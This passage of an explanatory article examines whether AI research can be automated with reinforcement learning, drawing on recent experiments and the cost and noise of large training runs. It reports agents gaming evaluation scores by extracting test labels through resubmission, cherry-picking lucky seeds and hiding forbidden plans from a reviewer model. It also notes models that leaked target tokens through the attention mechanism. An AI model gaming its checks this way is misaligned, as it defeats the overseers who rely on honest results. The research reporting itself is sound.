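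The same experiment shows why a measured result may not be enough. On projects with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92% of the original performance on average, but it fixed every bug in only 14% of the projects. Training on performance alone would have given a model little reward for finding the remaining bugs. Wu and colleagues' reward therefore also includes the share of planted bugs that the model fixed, as judged by another AI system. This means the reward again depends partly on a judge, but the judge has a record of each bug, so its task is closer to marking with an answer key than to reviewing new research.

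It's harder to say how well planted bugs represent the ones that ruin large runs. A specialist found 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible for real projects. But Greenblatt acknowledged that some bugs appear only when a developer starts up its whole distributed system, and demonstrating one of those takes a moderately large experiment.

He also suggested taking tasks from the real research a model does for its developer. The developer will often learn later whether a method worked, and could then turn that experiment into a new environment or reinforce the attempts that led to the discovery. These tasks would be more realistic than a speedrun, but there would be fewer of them, and each result would take longer to arrive.

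### Why not mathematics?

Patel said his intuition about how far this could go came from mathematics, where AI had made rapid progress by training on results that a computer can check. Greenblatt thinks machine learning is in some ways even better suited to this kind of training.

One reason is that partial progress is visible. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture often can't tell whether success is close, but a researcher trying to double the speed of a training run can see when the run is halfway there. This matters for training because, as *RePO* (2025) notes, every advantage is zero if every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Xiaomi's system drops any group in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. If the score in the worked example had been 1 for halving the training time to 90 seconds and 0 for anything slower, all eight attempts would have scored 0, and the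 model would have learned nothing from them, although some were clearly better than others. A model trying to prove a very hard theorem is in much the same position if the checker only accepts or rejects whole proofs. A developer can split the theorem into smaller steps, but then somebody has to find the right steps.

The other reason is that improvements in machine learning tend to stack. A researcher can usually combine a better optimiser with faster arithmetic and keep most of both gains, while two halves of different proofs rarely make a whole one. For example, the speedrun's time fell from 45 minutes to 81.2 seconds, a 33-fold improvement that would take nearly 70 successive cuts of 5%. No single contributor had to find anything dramatic, and a model can earn reward for each small cut.

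Stacking improvements can leave harmful components in place, though. Prime Intellect set two AI agents to work on the optimiser version of the speedrun and found that they kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When one agent did remove the harmful ones and retuned some settings, its run needed about 20 fewer steps out of roughly 2,950. Improvements also get harder to find. The Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before taking 0.6 seconds off the record, a gain of less than 1%. Such a small improvement was still measurable, but a model in training would have needed many attempts to find it by chance.

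### Where would scaling laws come from?

Patel's main objection to this part of the argument was about new concepts. He said that up to August 2026, AI had produced impressive results in mathematics, such as counterexamples to conjectures, but nothing like the invention of group theory. He gave scaling laws as an example of a similar invention in machine learning. These formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, predict how a model's loss falls as its size, training text and computing power grow.

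Knowing about scaling laws helps a developer train a better large model, so the idea eventually leads to a measurable reward, but only after several steps. Someone has to wonder how model size and data should grow together, design a family of experiments to find out, think of a useful way to plot the results, and apply the answer to an expensive training run. An AI that did everything except the last step would get no credit from an environment that scored only the large model. Patel contrasted this with simply lowering the loss of a nanoGPT model.

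Greenblatt replied that AI could already manage "baby's first new theory" in mathematics, by finding connections and constructions that improve people's understanding. He sees a continuum from there to founding a field, and expects AI to keep moving along it. He also thinks machine learning is much shallower than mathematics. He argued that its big ideas are simple and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly, whereas the deepest concepts in mathematics take a long time to understand.

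The second reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because an idea that is quick to explain can still be hard to think of. A developer could build an environment that rewards finding something like scaling laws by giving a model enough computing power for fifty small runs, asking it to predict the loss of a larger run that had already finished, and scoring the error. But whoever wrote that environment would already have suspected that loss is predictable across sizes, and that suspicion was a large part of the discovery. A less specific task, such as training the best possible model on a fixed budget, wouldn't give the idea away, but it would reward it less directly.

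Prime Intellect's experiment with AI agents gives a little support to Patel's side. The agents set records in the rounds where they could borrow from other people's work, but failed to improve on the baseline in a round where they could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check. However, these were general-purpose coding agents from the spring of 2026, so we can infer little from their results about a model trained on thousands of research tasks.

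Patel then suggested that the simple ideas would run out by 2030, after which machine learning might become more like modern mathematics. Greenblatt said that could be right, but he expected most of the remaining work to be building complicated infrastructure and having good intuitions about experiments. He was more worried about AI lacking those intuitions than about it lacking some deep insight. His example was training models to reason step by step with reinforcement learning. He thinks a determined team could have used this method with GPT-3 to get fairly interesting results in mathematics, years before anybody did, if it had got enough of the fiddly details right.

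Patel asked why the many researchers working on reasoning in 2022 hadn't succeeded sooner if cleverness was all it took. Greenblatt thought they would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs. More computing power would also have helped, since it can make up for a badly chosen setting or a slightly wrong implementation. Small environments can train a model to avoid both mistakes, and avoiding them doesn't require a new concept.

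## What happened when models learned or searched from research results?

Greenblatt's third premise is that a model trained on research tasks keeps getting better at them, even after it has passed the people who set them. By the end of 2026, several groups had built the loop this requires, in which an AI system proposes an idea, a computer tests it, and the system gets the result back. Some groups used the results for search, putting earlier results into the prompt and asking for better ideas while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Others used the results to train the model. Both approaches produced improvements, but most of the results that beat people came from search.

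### Hundreds of ideas per round

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues at Stanford describe a system they built to turn a language model's ideas into finished experiments. One model writes an idea in plain language, a coding model turns it into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of GPUs runs the changed program and returns a score.

The researchers gave the system two tasks. In the first, based on the nanoGPT speedrun, each idea got a 25-minute training run, and the score was one divided by the final loss. In the second, the system had to improve on GRPO for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and the score was the trained model's accuracy on problems held back from training. The researchers had to protect the first score early on because, several times during development, models changed the network's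 attention mechanism in a way that gave it access to the tokens it was supposed to predict.

The search ran for ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round on the first task and 50 on the second. After the first round, the model proposed both new ideas and variants of earlier ones that had beaten the baseline. Variants made up half the ideas at first, and their share grew as the search went on.

| | Starting method | Best found by search | Best human result |
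|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the GPT-2-sized model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results took very different amounts of effort. The 68.8% is from the best student in a graduate class that was assigned the same task. The 2.1 minutes is the speedrun record from December 2025, after many people had spent more than a year adding improvements. The search clearly worked, but the student's result was the only one of the two it could realistically match.

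The models differed in how long they kept finding better methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the 69.4% method in the second round, by removing some of GRPO's corrections and tuning the settings, and then found nothing better. GPT-5's results also stopped improving early. Only Claude Opus 4.5's results kept improving through most of the ten rounds. Feedback still helped GPT-5, which found better ideas when it could see earlier results than when it wrote the same number of ideas without seeing them.

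### Why the average improved and the best didn't

Si and colleagues then used the same scores to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO. Each group contained 128 ideas for the pretraining task or 256 for the mathematics task, and the pretraining experiments used 1,024 GPUs at once. If every idea had run for its full 25 minutes, the 68 rounds of pretraining experiments would have taken about 29,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $58,000, roughly eleven times as much as ten rounds of search.

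The model's ideas improved on average. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. But the score of the best idea in each round fluctuated without a clear trend. Even the improved average was well below the 48.0% that the unchanged starting method achieved, partly because ideas that crashed scored zero.

Those zeros help to explain what went wrong. In an invented example, suppose a safe tweak reliably gives 50% accuracy, while an ambitious idea gives 60% when its code works but crashes and scores zero four times out of five. In a group split evenly between the two, the mean score is 31%. Every safe tweak is 19 points above the mean. An ambitious idea is 29 points above it when it works and 31 below when it crashes, for an average of 19 below. GRPO therefore makes ambitious ideas rarer, although only they can reach 60%. As they become rarer, they also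 have fewer chances to succeed and be reinforced.

The trained model behaved much as this example predicts. At the start, 51 of its 128 pretraining ideas were one of two simple changes: swapping one standard normalisation layer for another, or averaging parameters over recent checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model also came to think for less time before answering. Ideas that followed longer thinking had crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

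*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected score, but a discovery needs only one result that beats the best known, so a model that fails on almost every attempt could still be what a researcher wants.

Crashes are only part of the explanation, however. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an 8-billion-parameter model to suggest improvements to software. It learned from records of past code changes, and a second model, the verifier, scored its ideas by predicting how much each would help. The researchers sorted the ideas into families of methods. If one family usually scores a little above the group mean, GRPO reinforces it, and the next group contains more of it. A more accurate verifier made this concentration worse. The largest family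 made up 49.1% of ideas with a verifier that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55% of the time, and 62.5% with one that was right 83% of the time. Scores on the training task rose, but average scores on other tasks fell slightly.

Si and colleagues at Stanford penalised ideas that shared too many words with earlier ones, but saw no clear gain before they stopped the run. The penalty probably targeted the wrong thing, since Zou and colleagues found that methods converged while wording stayed nearly as varied as before. Zou and colleagues instead subtract part of a family's usual scoring advantage from the score of every idea except the best in each family.

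In tests on a working recommendation system, that remedy raised the chance that at least one of three ideas would succeed from 79% to 83%, compared with 49% for human experts. This is the clearest case here of a trained model outdoing people at proposing ideas, although the domain is narrow and the model had most of its lead before the remedy.

In October 2026, Lin, Wang and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for reinforcement learning in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. They estimated that running all 25,600 proposals in a typical training setup would cost over $16 million, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict most of the results and ran only 200 real experiments to keep the predictions accurate.

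They then tested the trained model's proposals with real training runs on tasks it had not practised. They measured loss in thousandths of a bit per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits up text. For models that predict text in order, as most language models do, the average proposal raised loss by 7.9 before the proposing model was trained and lowered it by 17.1 afterwards. The best of four proposals lowered loss by 11.4 before that training and by 23.4 afterwards, compared with 8.8 for the best of four from GPT-6 Sol. The advantage held for a family of models that the researchers had left out of training.

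The collapse at Stanford therefore doesn't seem to reflect a general limit of reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues trained on 40 tasks instead of one, gave a bonus to less common kinds of change and penalised repeats. Any of these might explain the different result. Their test was also easier to pass, because the best of four proposals is much closer to an average than the best of 128. They didn't compare the model with human researchers.

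### Learning by imitation

A simpler kind of training used the 555 machine learning tasks that GPT-5 generated for Cai and colleagues. Of the 1,000 topics GPT-5 proposed, 86 failed because the pipeline found no suitable public dataset, and another 359 because GPT-5 could not get the resulting tasks to run after repeated debugging.

GPT-5 made about 34,000 attempts at the tasks. The researchers kept about 17,000 that beat the starter code and fit in the smaller models' context. They then trained three Qwen3 models to imitate these attempts, without any reinforcement learning.

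On MLGym, a benchmark of machine learning tasks, the combined score rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion model and 5.9% for the 14-billion model. On MLAgentBench, which uses different code and scoring, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420. These results varied a lot between runs, but every model improved on both benchmarks, and very few training tasks resembled the test tasks.

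Before training, the models often repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of turns. After training, they mostly escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting an answer in the wrong format. This suggests that they got better at carrying out experiments, but it is little evidence of whether they got better at choosing which ones to run.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

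Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested search on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels some training data, making mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the strong model perform as though the labels had all been correct. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

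PGR = (m − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and m is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method on the weak model's labels. If w is 60%, s is 80% and m is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

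The 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. Results on new data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was about twice the human one. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted Sonnet's preferences too crudely, but the small-model result clearly didn't carry over by itself.

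Each of the nine agents had started from a different suggestion, such as reweighting the data or looking inside the model. Without these suggestions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Nobody was updating the agents' parameters, so GRPO can't have caused this narrowing. Even without GRPO, language models seem to produce some ideas more often than others, and GRPO can strengthen this tendency.

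Wen and colleagues also reported that, in less formal tests, agents did better when they chose their own steps than when they followed a fixed workflow. They saw a similar weakness in evolutionary search, which may drop an idea because of one low score, whereas an agent can read the training log, find that a badly chosen setting caused the failure, and run the experiment again.

### Ten alignment failures

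The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents a broader job. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one H200, a successor to the H100.

A new method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

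| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model has represented as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request because of a trick in the wording | 67% |
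| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

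For each failure, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, the check for damage was fairly weak, since it could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the human ideas on all seven failures for which people had submitted them, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On jailbreaks, for example, they report that the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents' best method.

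The comparison favored the agents. The people submitted an idea once and never saw a result, while the agents tested about 150 methods per failure and kept the highest score, which probably includes some luck. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated testing than for the quality of the agents' individual ideas. Still, thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

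The last experiment was closer to a company's real work. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The score came from an automated audit, in which one AI system holds conversations with the model and judges its behaviour. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so it's unclear how much of the 65% would show up on a different test.

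### How the agents gamed the score

In the first Anthropic study, agents found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see which worked. They also learned to group solutions by the model that wrote them, since some models were right more often.

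Other tricks exploited the scoring itself. Agents picked the test questions they were least sure about, flipped one answer at a time, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score went up. Some trained the same method with many random starting values and kept the luckiest result. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

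The second study had stronger defences against cheating. Agents never saw the test questions, and another copy of Claude read their code before it could run. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure. The low rate is reassuring about these agents, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

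### A better result or a better researcher?

The two Anthropic studies and the evolutionary search at Stanford produced better training methods without changing the parameters of the models that found them. Patel's picture of GPT-7.5 becoming GPT-8 requires lasting gains in the model's own skill.

Letting an agent keep a record of its earlier work is one possible substitute for training. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for most of them. They ran each agent both with its files and conversation from earlier problems and without them. After a quarter of the time, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

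Training a model on past experiments may work better than giving it their records to read. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 300 real experiments, its average proposal on the tasks above gained 6.2, no better than without them. The much smaller model they had trained gained 17.1, with only 200 real experiments. Training needs enough material, however. When they trained the same small model to imitate the proposals in those 300 records, its average proposal got worse. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also compares the two approaches on two mathematical discovery tasks. Using the scores to update the parameters of the model that proposed search procedures gave better final results than adding feedback to its prompt.

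Changing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee a better researcher either. The method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* trains a model while it works on a single problem, then returns the best solution it found. This is still a kind of search, because the training succeeds if it produces one record-breaking answer, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Lin and colleagues and Cai and colleagues tested their trained models on new tasks, which is more relevant to Greenblatt's premise, and both groups found improvements. But neither group compared its models with human researchers on those tasks, or used a trained model to build a successor and then train it.

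## Why do large training runs fit reinforcement learning badly?

When Patel asked which part of AI research is least verifiable, Greenblatt said it was probably "making calls on large experiments", because a developer gets only a few tries at them. His examples were deciding which large tests to run before the main run, what to include in the main run, and how to choose a setting when the evidence is unclear. He thinks that, of all AI research tasks, AI might struggle most with these decisions, but he expects practice on other tasks to make it good at them eventually.

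Frontier-scale runs are too expensive for a developer to put into environments and train on the results. Even if money were unlimited, the results would depend partly on luck, wouldn't show which decisions were good, and would arrive late.

### The price of one update

Suppose a developer trains a model on 64 research tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each, so one update takes 512 attempts. At $50 an attempt, an update costs $25,600, and a hundred updates cost about $2.6 million, which is what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. If each attempt includes a $100 million training run, a single update costs $51.2 billion.

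The $100 million price is illustrative but not extravagant. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, which would pay for five such attempts, less than one group of eight. The roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing of all kinds in 2026 would not quite cover one update.

Smaller groups would be cheaper, but a group needs at least two attempts for the model to learn anything from comparing them, and two attempts would still cost $200 million. GRPO would also make poor use of that comparison. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, two attempts with different scores always get advantages of +1 and −1, so a tiny difference due to luck would change the model as much as a breakthrough.

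Time is also a constraint. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. At three months each, 512 runs would take 128 years one after another. Running them all at once would take 512 times as much hardware as one run.

Cheaper chips won't remove the problem, because a frontier-scale run is by definition close to the largest a developer can afford. If today's $100 million run eventually costs $1 million, developers will make their hardest decisions about much larger runs.

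### How much of a result is luck?

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeatedly trained a model with 300 million parameters and found that the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Changing only the starting values, or only the order of the text, produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

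Suppose a new optimiser really does lower the loss of this model by 0.004, half of that standard deviation. If a researcher trains the model once with the new optimiser and once with the old one, the better optimiser will win only about 64% of the time. To be more confident, the researcher has to repeat both runs. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs needed for each option is approximately

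n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, δ is the true improvement, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. When δ is half of σ, n is about 63. The table uses Hugging Face's standard $600 test for the cheap runs.

| True improvement | Runs per option | Cost of testing both options at $600 a run | Cost at $100 million a run |
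|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the run-to-run variation | 4 | $4,800 | $800 million |
| Equal to it | 16 | $19,200 | $3.2 billion |
| Half of it | 63 | $75,600 | $12.6 billion |
| A quarter of it | 252 | $302,400 | $50.4 billion |

Large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short first phase of training on artificial sequences of brackets in a model with 3 billion parameters. In three pairs of runs, the average benchmark score was between 54.0 and 54.5 without this phase, and adding it raised the score by 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. That gain is about seven times the standard deviation of the baseline scores, so a single pair of runs would probably have been enough to detect it.

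It's hard to say which of these cases is typical of frontier-scale runs, because measuring the variation would mean repeating them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes that as too expensive at large scale and proposes measuring how much scores vary between the last few saved versions of a single run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of training for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and found that the average score varied by about 0.1 points. Both methods miss any variation that comes from earlier in training. Large runs may well be steadier than small ones, since each update averages over more text, but a developer with one run can't tell whether it was unusual. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 additional small models with different random seeds. Most behaved very consistently, but a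 few were outliers.

How much results vary between training runs also depends on the measure. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that benchmark scores varied greatly, even when every run used the same text in the same order. Loss on Wikipedia text was fairly stable, but it is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The error bars that researchers commonly give for benchmark scores leave out the variation between runs, because they only account for the choice of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the variation from the choice of questions.

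Reinforcement learning can work even when individual comparisons aren't statistically significant. A reward that favours the better optimiser 64% of the time still pushes the model in the right direction on average, and over thousands of attempts most of the luck cancels out. A developer can pay for thousands of attempts at a cheap task, but with frontier-scale runs the model would learn from only a handful of results, some of which would be misleading.

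### Thirty decisions and one model

Suppose a developer makes 30 changes to its training recipe, trains a large model, and gets a lower loss than before. Some of the changes probably helped, some did nothing, and a few may have done harm. Each change can be included or left out, which gives over a billion possible combinations, and the run tested one of them.

How hard it is to assign credit depends on how the changes interact. If the effects of the 30 changes add up and there is no noise, 31 well-chosen runs are enough to work out all of them, one for each change and one for the starting point. At $100 million a run, that is $3.1 billion. If each change can also alter the effect of any other, there are 435 pairs to consider as well. If Greenblatt is right that improvements in machine learning usually stack, the credit problem is much milder.

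Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied the general version of this problem mathematically. They compared a learner that gets a reward after each step of an episode with one that sees only the total at the end. The question is how many episodes each needs to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that comes within a small distance ε of the best possible one. For the learner that sees only the total, they give an algorithm that needs at most roughly

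C × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, and d measures how complicated the rewards and values are that the algorithm has to learn. C measures how hard it is to collect experience that covers all the situations the possible policies could lead to.

This bound is about H times the comparable bound for a learner that gets a reward at every step. Seeing only the final result of 30 decisions in a row would therefore raise the number of episodes guaranteed to be enough by a factor of about 30. Halving ε would multiply it by four. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for a learner that gets no numerical rewards and is told only which of two episodes was better.

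They also construct problems in which the penalty for seeing only the total reward is far worse, even though an episode has only two steps. A learner that sees the reward at each step needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d, whatever algorithm it uses. Doubling d then roughly squares the number of episodes, instead of multiplying it by four. These problems are as hard as a known search problem in which almost every attempt earns the same reward, so a learner gets no hint until it comes close to the answer by chance.

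The factor of 30 comes from worst-case bounds, so we shouldn't read it as a forecast for training runs. A language model that has read thousands of machine learning papers also starts with much better guesses than the learner in the theory. The results still suggest that learning from outcomes alone can work. In well-behaved problems, a learner can make up for the missing feedback with more episodes, which is reasonable when an episode costs $50.

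Using a model that predicts reward from past results to guide exploration may not reduce the number of episodes needed. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that this approach can fail if the learner fits the reward model separately from its estimates of long-term value. The predictions can keep leading the learner back to places where it gets no new information, so it never detects its error.

### Results that arrive too late

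By the time a four-month training run produces a result, the methods it tested are four months old. This became a more serious problem in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss falls by 0.04 to 0.05 in the three or four months that a large run takes, a drop that used to take about two years.

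The figures don't show how much of this came from better methods and how much from more computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. Either way, a decision that was right when the run began may be out of date by the time it ends, and rewarding it would then teach the model to repeat an outdated choice.

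The model that made the decision will also have changed if the developer keeps training it on small tasks during those months, so the reward will be for choices that a much earlier version made. GRPO can correct for small changes in the model, but not for hundreds of updates. Pausing the training would avoid the mismatch, but the developer would lose four months of progress.

Sometimes a single result reflects a much longer period of work. According to gw, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. An AI system that had made good decisions in the first of those years would have been rewarded only much later, and would have shared the credit with everyone who worked on the model after that.

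Patel pointed out that even after training ends, researchers may need to see how people get on with a model before they know whether it is any good. His example was GPT-4.5.

### What reward did GPT-4.5 deserve?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls it OpenAI's largest model and reports that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. It answered 78% of a set of questions about people correctly, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. But it did worse than o1 and o3-mini, another reasoning model, on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, which include a lot of difficult science and programming. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time, and placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

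In the system card, OpenAI also said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but it deleted that line within hours (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*). The model cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and OpenAI said it might not keep offering the model to other companies in the long term. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks", but he praised its advice and said that using it felt like talking to a thoughtful person.

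Much of the rest of the story is rumour. Two unnamed former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, and gave it a more modest name when it fell short. eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* repeats reports that the model was weak at coding because OpenAI was short of training data. Greenblatt said people at OpenAI famously thought it was "a bit of a bust". None of these accounts shows which decisions, if any, were at fault.

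The run had at least one real bug. ZenML, a software company, describes a fault that appeared rarely but throughout the run, in the sum function of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. The team had already done several large test runs by then. It isn't clear that the bug made the finished model noticeably worse.

The loss figures OpenAI published in 2026 make the GPT-4.5 run look much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, while GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text and changed how its models split text into tokens. Still, GPT-4.5 seems to have been much better at predicting the next token than most of the models that followed it.

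The GPT-4.5 run would have scored high in an environment that rewarded low loss, but low in one that rewarded usefulness per dollar. Epoch AI notes that developers found much better ways to scale up reasoning training around September 2024. OpenAI then used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, because spending on the later stages of training brought better returns. The decision to build a very large model may therefore have looked sensible when OpenAI made it and poor by the time anyone could judge the result. It's hard to see how an AI system could learn the right lesson from this through any single score.

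### People learn from few runs too

Human researchers face the same problems. OpenAI's published losses cover only 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to late 2026. Someone who had worked there throughout would have seen those 13 results and perhaps some from unreleased models, not the 512 used for the update in the example. Even those runs aren't clean repetitions, because the equipment and software also change. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company couldn't have trained the model on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4.

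The strongest reply to the arithmetic above is that some people seem to be good at making these decisions, though no human researcher learned from thousands of frontier-scale runs. The arithmetic rules out giving a model thousands of rewards from such runs. The important question is how much an AI system can learn from a dozen large runs, combined with everything it knows from smaller ones.

People learn more from a training run than its final score. They look at the loss curve, read the error messages, notice that a spike began when the run reached a certain batch of text, and form a theory about why. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that reinforcement learning wastes this information by reducing a long record to one number. It describes an alternative called Feedback Descent, in which an evaluator writes what was good and bad about each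 attempt, and a language model uses the comments to write a better one.

The researchers tested the method on designing molecules that bind to a chosen protein. A simulator scored each molecule, and the evaluator also listed its properties. In one example, a molecule bound weakly because it lacked a basic amine, a chemical group that helps it attach to the protein, so an obvious next step was to add one. The score alone would not have suggested this. On average, the method needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than a reinforcement learning system built for the task.

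A saving of that size would still leave the $51.2 billion update costing about $13.5 billion, so it doesn't solve the cost problem. Feedback Descent is also a form of search, so it improves the molecule, not the language model. Lin and colleagues found with GPT-6 Sol that written records don't always help.

Logs can help a developer find a bug, because a bug often leaves traces in the run where it occurred. They are much less useful for judging whether a different optimiser would have done better, since the developer never trained that model. Human researchers have the same difficulty, which may partly explain why their large runs sometimes disappoint. Greenblatt mentioned rumours of several disappointing runs besides GPT-4.5, and thinks such failures are one reason developers have kept their models smaller than he would have expected.

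Greenblatt also thinks developers can train models to learn from limited information. They could build many environments where a model has to work out an unfamiliar situation quickly, with limited resources, and where a mistake can leave it much worse off. Each environment could be cheap, even if the model later used the skill on decisions about very expensive runs. Patel was sceptical, because the very clever people he knows aren't much use in fields they don't understand well. Greenblatt asked how long those people had been given to learn.

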